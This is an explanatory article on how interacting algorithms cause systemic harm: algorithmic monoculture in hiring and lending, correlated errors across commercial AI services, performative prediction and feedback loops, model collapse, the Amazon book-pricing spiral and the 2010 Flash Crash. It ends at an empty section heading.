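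| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would average if neither did. If they share a ranking, the second firm has to take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong, whereas a separate evaluation could identify a good candidate whom the first firm underrated. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when neither does.

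Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some algorithm has this effect whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain kind of random error, sharing a ranking can even be better than using separate, equally accurate ones.

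The effect can be small and depend on narrow conditions. In the three-candidate example, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A more accurate algorithm improves hiring, and a less accurate one is not worth using for a firm whose competitor already uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, but they show that losses can be much larger when a bad hire costs a firm more than the firm gains from the hire.

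Later research has put limits on the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report that when firms choose freely among ranking methods, the total quality of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. That still allows a large loss, but they say the gap is usually much smaller. (Manish Raghavan is an author of the 2021 paper too.)

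### What applicants gain and lose

Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms hire anyone they want, but in real markets applicants also choose between offers. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market with many firms, many applicants and a fixed number of jobs. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with random error, and in a monoculture they all share the same estimate instead of making their own. They make offers to every applicant whose estimate is above a cut-off, which settles at the level that fills the jobs.

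A shared estimate changes who gets a job but not how many people go without one, because the number of jobs is fixed. It gives each applicant only one chance to get a high score, so the cut-off falls until the jobs are full.

When firms judge separately, an applicant's chances depend on their highest score. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. A single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29 around the true value. The highest of 25 estimates is about 0.46 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.04. Nearly everyone's highest score is too high by a similar amount, so the ranking is close to correct. With enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants, even though each firm judges poorly on its own. This requires large errors to be rare. Hedden and Raghavan note that if large errors are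 common enough, separate judgements can turn hiring into a lottery.

When firms share an algorithm, they select weaker applicants on average, but the applicants who get jobs are happier with them, because anyone above the cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. Some strong applicants are more likely to get their first choice with a shared algorithm but also more likely to end up with nothing, so their preference depends on how much risk they can bear. Sending more applications helps only when firms judge applicants separately. Separate judging therefore favours people who can afford to apply widely, and US colleges charged application fees of up to $100 in 2022–23. As the theory predicts, Kim and colleagues found in a simulation with real résumés that a shared algorithm led to better matches and reduced the benefit of applying widely.

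Lending differs because the number of loans is not fixed. A lender can approve everyone above its cut-off, so correlated errors can change how many people get any credit. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 20% of reliable borrowers and wrongly accepts 10% of people who will default.

| | All lenders make the same errors | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrower refused by all five | 20% | 0.03% |
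| Future defaulter accepted by at least one | 10% | 41% |

If five lenders' models make independent errors, a reliable borrower is almost guaranteed to find a loan, but a future defaulter also has five chances to be approved by mistake. To turn away fewer reliable borrowers without approving more defaulters, lenders need better information about borrowers, not just a wider variety of models.

Markets can also respond to agreement between models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose for the shippers, and prices, capacity and ratings adjusted in response. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions.

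### How often does every model fail the same person?

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial AI services sold between 2020 and 2022 got the same items wrong. It used 11 datasets covering emotions in faces, spoken commands and whether a text was positive or negative. Three companies' systems had classified every item, so the researchers could count the items that all three got wrong. The table gives three of the datasets. The independent rates are how often all three systems would fail on the same item if their errors were unrelated, calculated by multiplying the three error rates.

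| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| YELP (text) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In many cases, about half of the best system's errors were shared by both of the others.

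Improving one system did little for the people whom all three failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Both competitors also got 27% of the items the system could have corrected wrong, but only 10% of the items it did correct. For example, Amazon's system became more accurate on a set of reviews called WAIMAI, but the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong did not fall. A company that tracks only its own accuracy would count this as progress, even though customers with no working alternative were no better off.

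Some items being harder than others could explain much of this, as it does for other correlated errors. The researchers could roughly reproduce the pattern by assuming that about a quarter of the items were 3.5 times as hard as average. They chose not to adjust their main results for difficulty, because an item that is hard for these systems may be easy for a person. Human labellers agreed on some of the faces that all three systems got wrong.

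Replacing the models with people would not necessarily help. The researchers also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. But unlike the dermatologists, the models were more prone to failing together on the darkest skin, where they did so 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often.

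*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on actual job applications from pymetrics, a company whose models screened about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The researchers counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, since employers were unlikely to consider them further.

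Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, these figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that significantly more people were rejected from every position than independent decisions would predict.

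Part of the reason is that Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and different employers sometimes shared the same model. A person who applied to several employers in one year therefore did not get a fresh assessment each time.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but applicants don't apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real applications through other applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

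The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more universal rejections than chance would produce. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single provider. The comparison is limited because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics data, in turn, contain no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for every job they tried.

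The same data also show that a test of the combined system can miss problems in its parts. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions, the models recommended every racial group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most-recommended group, the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. When they examined each position separately, the rate for Black applicants was significantly below that threshold in 10.6% of positions.

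### Is rejection everywhere a separate wrong?

According to Hedden and Raghavan, who disagree with them, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a person rejected everywhere by the same algorithm suffers a wrong beyond the separate rejections. Someone misjudged by one firm can try another if the firms use different algorithms, but if they all use the same one, a single misjudgement can shut that person out of an entire field of work. Creel and Hellman object to this even when the people excluded share no race, sex or other social category, so the wrong they see is not just discrimination.

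In later work, Creel bases the objection on what people could reasonably refuse to accept. People shut out by the system could reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion without merely shifting it to others. Creel's main concern is the first stage of hiring, where an algorithm decides whose application a human will read.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is usually fixed, as in Peng and Garg's model, so someone has to go without one. A candidate rejected by one firm may also still get a job at another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second. Using many algorithms can also leave out good people. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up with no job if each firm has a different first choice.

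They also question whether fairness requires everyone to have a chance. A coin toss may be fair when two candidates have equal claims to one job, but candidates usually differ in merit, and it may be fair to give the job to the stronger one every time. On this view, if ten lenders all refuse someone who would default on any loan, each lender has decided correctly and their agreement doesn't wrong anyone.

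Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if chances should be proportional to merit, a fixed ranking can come closer to that ideal than a lottery. Suppose two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%. Always choosing the stronger one puts each candidate's chance off by 10 percentage points, while a coin toss puts each off by 40.

A shared algorithm might leave out the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm responds when people gain qualifications or experience, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the following year, B is still not hired.

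These replies work best when the shared ranking is accurate and the number of places is fixed. The pymetrics models instead recommended everyone who scored at least 0.5, so the number of applicants reaching a human reader could rise or fall. Lenders with fixed cut-offs work similarly. If the shared score is wrong about someone, that one error can cause all ten refusals.

Hedden and Raghavan find more merit in the objection that a monoculture wastes information by replacing many judgements with one. But a single algorithm can also combine many judgements. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate chose the best people, followed closely by firms judging separately. A shared algorithm with only one estimate did worst. To build the average, firms would have to pool data that they now collect separately, which may not be worth doing.

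### Giving people a chance at random

One proposed remedy is to make some decisions by lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to something even if they do not receive it. When there is not enough for everyone, holding a lottery respects each person's claim by giving them a chance, and people with stronger claims can get better odds.

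The cost depends on how accurate the model's estimates are. Suppose the lender can offer a reduced interest rate to 100 of 200 struggling customers. Its model estimates that the lower rate would prevent default in 60% of cases among 100 of them and in 50% of cases among the other 100.

| How the lender chooses | Expected defaults prevented |
|---|---|
| The 100 customers with the higher estimate | 60 |
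| Lottery with odds in proportion to the estimates | 55.5 |
| Lottery with equal odds | 55 |

An equal lottery leads to five more defaults if the estimates are right, but to no extra defaults if the gap between the groups is only noise and the true figure is 55% for everyone. A lender could therefore limit the extra defaults by choosing the clearest cases directly and using a lottery only for people whom the model can't reliably tell apart.

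Creel prefers each firm to randomise its own screening. Suppose ten employers use the same algorithm, and each gives applicants just below the cut-off a 10% chance of a human reading their application. One who applies to all ten then has a 65% chance that at least one person will read their application, up from zero. But recruiters must either read more applications or turn away others who scored higher. If the number of jobs is fixed, the lottery only changes who goes without one, so it may fail Creel's own test that a remedy should not merely move the exclusion to other people. Creel could answer that a human reading is valuable in itself, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is worth much to someone who never hears about it and does not get the job.

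A lottery also helps the lender learn which people below its cut-off would repay, which it cannot do if it never approves any of them. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to a monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Groups that kept separate records were more likely to gather enough evidence together to identify it.

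## When models change the data that other models learn from

A lender never sees whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so its models learn only from the people it accepts. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) notes that hiring models have the same limitation, because employers see job performance only for the people they hire.

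When several models run side by side, any model that can turn people away also changes the data the others learn from. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender and 600 of them would default. The fraud model removes 300 of the 600 and, for simplicity, nobody else. The credit-scoring model then trains on 9,700 accounts with 300 defaults, a rate of 3.1%. Later the fraud team loosens its model to save on manual checks, and it removes only 100 of the 600. The lender now has 9,900 accounts with 500 defaults, a rate of 5.1%, but the unchanged credit-scoring model still forecasts 3.1%, or about 306 defaults.

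The forecast can be much further out for some applicants. Suppose the fraud model catches people mainly by their new phone numbers.

| Defaults among | All applicants | Accounts if the fraud model removes 300 | Accounts if the fraud model removes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with new phone numbers | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | 220 of 900 (24%) |
| Everyone else | 280 of 9,000 (3.1%) | 280 of 9,000 (3.1%) | 280 of 9,000 (3.1%) |

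While the fraud model removes 300 people, the credit-scoring model learns that applicants with new phone numbers are slightly safer than others. This is true of the accounts it trains on, so a holdout test on the same accounts confirms it. Once the fraud team loosens its model, nearly a quarter of the customers with new phone numbers default, but the credit-scoring model still gives them better scores than other applicants. The population stability index for the two groups is only about 0.005, so monitoring would probably miss the change until customers defaulted.

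The credit team could treat this as ordinary drift and retrain, but the new model would be accurate only until the fraud team changed its model again. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, argue that when decisions alter later training data, developers need to model that particular feedback rather than rely on a general account of shifting data.

### Predictions that change the outcome

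In this example, the fraud model only hides defaults that would have happened anyway. A prediction can also help cause what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model estimates a high risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes the model predicts.

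Suppose 2% of the lender's customers would default if it ignored risk when setting interest rates, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the default rate by raising those interest rates. A model trained on the original data forecasts 2%. Once the lender sets interest rates by that forecast, 3.2% of customers default. Retraining on the new data raises the forecast to 3.2%, which raises the default rate to 3.9%. Further retraining raises it to 4.4% and so on towards 5%, where forecast and outcome agree (2% + 0.6 × 5% = 5%). Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap.

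Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining of one model always settles down if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constants γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining settles if the data shift little in response to the model and the loss rises steeply away from a single best model.

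*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also gives the speed of convergence. After t rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance. In the interest-rate example, ε is 0.6 and the loss is squared error, which makes β equal to γ, so the bound is 0.6ᵗ times the starting distance.

Above the threshold, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 1 if the forecast is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining moves the forecast back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the same threshold for ordinary retraining.

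A stable model can still be a poor one. At 5%, the lender's forecast matches the default rate exactly, so the model passes a back-test, even though only 2% of customers would default without the extra charges. A model that forecast 0% for everyone would have a lower average squared error (0.020 against 0.0475), because lower charges would lead to fewer defaults. Retraining can't produce that model, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

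### Stable alone, unstable together

Suppose the credit-limit model affects missed payments too, because customers with low limits have less room to absorb an unexpected bill. Both models retrain on accounts that both have influenced. A model's error is the distance between its forecasts and those at which retraining would change neither model. After each round, that error is 0.6 times the model's own previous error plus 0.5 times the other model's previous error.

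If a team tests either model while holding the other fixed, errors shrink by 40% a round. The table shows what happens if the credit-scoring model starts with an error of 1 and the credit-limit model starts with none.

| Round | Credit-scoring model, retraining alone | Credit-scoring model, both retraining | Credit-limit model, both retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
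| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 15 | Below 0.01 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

After one round, the credit-scoring team sees exactly the improvement its tests predicted, but the credit-limit model now has an error of 0.5. Once the two errors are equal, each round multiplies them by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so they double in about seven rounds. If the models retrain monthly, staff have months to notice, whereas pricing and trading models can complete a round in seconds. The growth would eventually stop at a limit that the calculation leaves out, such as a legal cap on interest rates.

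Control engineers check for this with the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. Suppose the credit-limit model had a constant error of 1. In each round, the credit-scoring model would keep 0.6 of its existing error and add 0.5, so its error would build up to 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. The credit-limit model responds to the credit-scoring model in the same way, so the loop gain is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56.

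According to the small-gain theorem, a standard result in control theory, two stable systems remain stable when connected in a loop if the product of their gains is below 1. For the lender, this means each model must take on less than 0.4 of the other's error. At 0.3, the shared error would shrink by 10% a round.

Two models can settle even when the theorem does not guarantee that they will. For example, a pair with gains of 1.25 would still settle if an overestimate in the first model raised the second's estimate, but an overestimate in the second lowered the first's. The theorem is useful in practice because each team can estimate its own model's gain without seeing the other model, for example by feeding in deliberately distorted data or running a closed-loop simulation, and could include that number in a validation report. Someone would still have to know that the two models form a loop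 and multiply their gains.

Many weak connections can also add up to make a group of models unstable. Suppose each model keeps 0.6 of its own error and takes on 0.05 of every other model's error. Eight such models are stable together (0.6 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.95), but ten are not (0.6 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.05).

### Several learners, one population

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends Perdomo and colleagues' condition to several decision-makers. In one of its examples, mapping apps forecast travel times, and drivers change those times by following the apps' routes. In another, ride-hailing companies compete for the same passengers, so one company's prices affect the demand another is trying to forecast. Each company can train its model without access to its rivals' models. The models are connected only because each company's choices change the data the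 others see.

Let εᵢ be how far model i's data can shift when the whole set of models changes by one unit, and let βᵢ and γᵢ describe its loss as before. In this setting, repeated retraining converges if

ρ = √(Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1.

With one model, this condition reduces to Perdomo and colleagues' condition, as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. Each additional model adds a positive term. If every model has a ratio of 0.6, the condition holds for one model (ρ = 0.6) and for two (0.85), but not for three (1.04). For the lender's pair, each εᵢ is about 0.78, because it includes the response to both models, and ρ is about 1.10. Like the small-gain theorem, the condition guarantees stability when it holds, but the system may still be stable when it doesn't.

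*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies what can happen when learners have more influence. In its model, several learners forecast the same outcome, and the outcome moves against their combined forecasts, much as a road may stay clear because every app predicted a jam. Each learner has some influence on the outcome, as a hedge fund does through its capital. The learners adjust their models in steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step.

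For given levels of influence, the forecasts provably converge if the learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, there are settings in which enough total influence makes the forecasts chaotic, so that two sets of learners that start almost identically can follow completely different paths.

In one simulation, the stable value was 0.7, the learning rate was 0.05 and the total influence was 14. The forecasts and their errors never settled. The paper's equations imply that at this learning rate, forecasts close to 0.7 return to it only if total influence is below about 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, eight learners can share the population, but a ninth makes the forecasts unstable. Halving the learning rate raises the limit on total influence to about 18.

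A model can therefore pass validation and later become unstable because other companies have entered its market. The proof of chaos covers a narrow case in which all learners use the same learning rate and choose weights for only two features. It shows that chaos is possible, but not how often real markets come near it.

### Loops in policing and recommendation

Most of the evidence on particular loops comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues examined software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records become new training data. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another. Each day, the software picks an area with odds proportional to its recorded crime. Dividing patrols in proportion to the crime rates would send about 48% to the first area and 52% to the second.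 They proved that the software eventually sends every patrol to the second area. If the two rates are equal, the division of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the early records.

Another run of the simulation used data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Based on estimates of drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the area with 609, but the simulated software sent all of them there.

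Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because in the simulation these reports don't depend on where the police go. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the busier area's share at about 60%, which is close to correct. But when they tested PredPol, a commercial system, its forecasts remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. All these results assume that police and residents record crime at its true rate, an assumption that favors the software.

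A lender can create the same loop if its investigators check only the payments with the highest fraud scores and its fraud model learns only from the cases they confirm.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated groups of 100 users who chose from ranked recommendations. When they trained each recommender once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. When they retrained at each of 90 steps, every recommender except one that ranked items at random made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would, with no matching gain in how much users valued their choices. Users who did worse than others tended to be those whose choices had become most alike.

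Such loops don't always reduce variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which retraining a shared language model on its users' writing shifts the style they converge on. If all users conform equally, retraining doesn't change how much they differ from one another.

Chaney and colleagues also warn that data from a live recommender favour new recommenders that resemble it, even in a holdout test. A lender has the same problem when it compares two candidate credit-scoring models on past accounts. The old models approved every one of those accounts, so the comparison leaves out good customers whom the old models rejected but a candidate would have accepted.

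### Training on other models' output

Language models learn from text on the web, and other models now write some of that text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) considers it a strong possibility that future models will learn from other models' output. Most earlier studies examined the simpler case in which each model trains on its predecessor's output. Several found that quality falls with each generation until the models are useless, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

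Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these studies mostly discarded the old data in each generation, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each generation's output. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with equally large sets of purely synthetic stories.

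A simple calculation shows why the results differ. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of data, and chance variation in each batch adds an error with variance 1. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the errors add up, and the variance after n generations is n. If the lender instead keeps all the data, the new batch in generation i is only 1/i of the total, so its error adds a variance of only 1/i². The total variance, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

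| Generation | Replace the data | Replace the data with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep all real and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit on error for linear regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that error in that setting grows without bound, with probability one, if each generation replaces the data. When data accumulates instead, a limit of 1.64 still allows 64% more error than training on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) treats this as the main drawback of accumulation, because the growing amount of synthetic data makes the final model worse than one trained without any.

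The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if error stays within a limit, while others count any lasting loss of quality as collapse. They also disagree about the facts. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted in mixed data and another in which researchers argue that accumulation only delays it. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, error rose slowly in a model that generated faces. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details like glasses disappeared.

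Research from 2026 has examined how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that models need a high enough share of real data to remain stable. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generators of the type used for images were trained in every generation on fresh real data and output from the latest model. Errors still accumulated when 10% of the data was fresh. However, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion under which repeated estimates of a normal distribution don't collapse even if the share of real data falls towards zero.

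These results are compatible because the share of real data is only part of what matters. In the simple calculation, a generation that trains on 10% fresh data and 90% output from its predecessor keeps 0.9 of the previous error. The variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, which is still poor. With 50% fresh data, it levels off at about 1.3. Keeping all past data does better than the 10% mixture, even after the real share has fallen to 1%, because each new batch adds so little error. But the calculation assumes that the world doesn't change. A fraud team that kept all its old data would continue to train its models on patterns that fraudsters had abandoned.

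A lender can run into a version of this problem without training a language model if it uses one model to label past cases as fraud or not fraud, then trains its next fraud model on those labels. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines how such labels can lead a screening step to discard useful variables. For example, if the labels don't reflect the effect of an applicant's time at an address, the screening model may drop that variable as irrelevant, and the next fraud model can't recover it.

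### Breaking a loop, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to approve a few of the applicants the models would refuse, chosen at random. Suppose the models would refuse 2,000 applicants a year, and the lender approves 100 of them at random. If 20 default at a cost of $3,000 each and the other 80 earn $100 each, the trial loses $52,000. In return, the lender learns that 20% of the applicants its models refuse would default, give or take 8 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many approvals and cost four times as much.

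Lower credit limits make the trial cheaper, but customers with $500 of credit may behave differently from customers with $5,000. The random approvals also have to bypass every model that can refuse an applicant. If the credit team approves people at random only after the fraud model has screened them, the team still learns nothing about the applicants the fraud model rejected.

A cheaper option is to correct the existing data for how they were collected. If police visit one area 90% of the time and another 10%, Ensign and colleagues recommend discarding 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. In their simulations, this brought the forecasts to about the correct rates. But if the two areas have equal crime rates, this leaves only 18% of the records. Giving more weight to records from rarely visited areas keeps all the data, but a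 few records can then dominate the result. In Chaney and colleagues' preliminary tests, weighting made recommendations more useful and users less alike. Neither correction can supply outcomes for an area that police never visit or for applicants that a lender always refuses.

To make such corrections, the lender needs to know which model made each decision. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record which recommender was running when users made their choices, and Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the version of the decision policy. These records are cheap to store, but every team has to log its versions consistently. They are more useful when the fraud team tightens its model, because the credit team can then rerun the new version on past applicants, remove the accounts that version would have refused and retrain immediately. If the fraud team loosens its model, the credit team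 needs outcomes for people the lender turned away, which no log contains.

Slower retraining works well when models overshoot, as in Piliouras and Yu's simulations, where smaller steps let the forecasts settle. When errors reinforce each other, it only slows their growth. If the lender's two models moved only a fifth of the way to their newly trained values in each round, their shared error would grow by 2% a round instead of 10%. It would double in 35 rounds instead of seven, giving staff more time to find the problem. But both models would also respond more slowly to real changes, such as a rise in unemployment.

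## Pricing and trading models that react to each other

Pricing and trading models can form a feedback loop without being retrained, because they often use other models' latest prices as inputs. Two of them can react to each other for days while their owners change nothing.

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them, which Adweek quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

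0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Ten such rounds raise a price of $2,198,177.95 to $23,698,655.93, the peak that bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed to $134.97. By 23 April the price had risen to $237.19. If no one intervened, the same two rules would raise a price of $134.97 past $23 million in 51 days.

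Both rules make sense if the competitor's price stays fixed. If bordeebook had held its price at $50, profnath would have charged $49.92 and remained the cheaper seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more than profnath because it did not have a copy and would have to cover the cost of buying profnath's to fill an order (Druett, 2011). Either rule would have passed a test against a list of fixed prices.

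The loop gain is the product of the two multipliers, and prices rise without limit if it is above 1. If bordeebook had used profnath's rule too, both prices would have fallen by about 0.3% a day and halved in about seven months. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* quotes Eisen's remark that the sellers' software had no built-in sanity check. Without knowing anything about the other's rule, either seller could have stopped the rise by requiring a person to approve any price above $500.

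### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. The figures below come from an edited summary of their report, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

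The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled investors, and by 2:30 pm the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Each minute, its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

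Limiting the seller to 9% of trading volume is cautious only if volume is a good guide to how many contracts other investors want. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

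A simplified calculation shows how this can feed on itself. Let B be the volume that would trade each minute without the fund, and suppose high-frequency traders resell each of the fund's contracts k times. The volume in minute t is then

Vₜ = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × Vₜ₋₁.

If nobody resells the contracts, volume settles at 1.1 times B. With five resales it settles at 2.2 times B, so the fund sells twice as fast. With more than about ten, volume rises every minute until something outside the loop stops it. The fund's program contained only the 9%, and the number of resales, k, depended on how other firms' programs behaved that afternoon.

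The E-Mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Meanwhile, the price dropped another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then kept rising, even though the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

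By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices, used trading systems that paused automatically after large price moves. Their staff had to check whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether exchanges would cancel the day's trades. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price then met only placeholder bids, some as low as one cent, which market makers posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

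Pausing was a sensible precaution for each market maker, since it protected the firm from trading on faulty data. A bank validating such a system would probably have counted the pause in the system's favour. The shares lost their buyers because so many firms paused at the same time.

### Who or what caused it?

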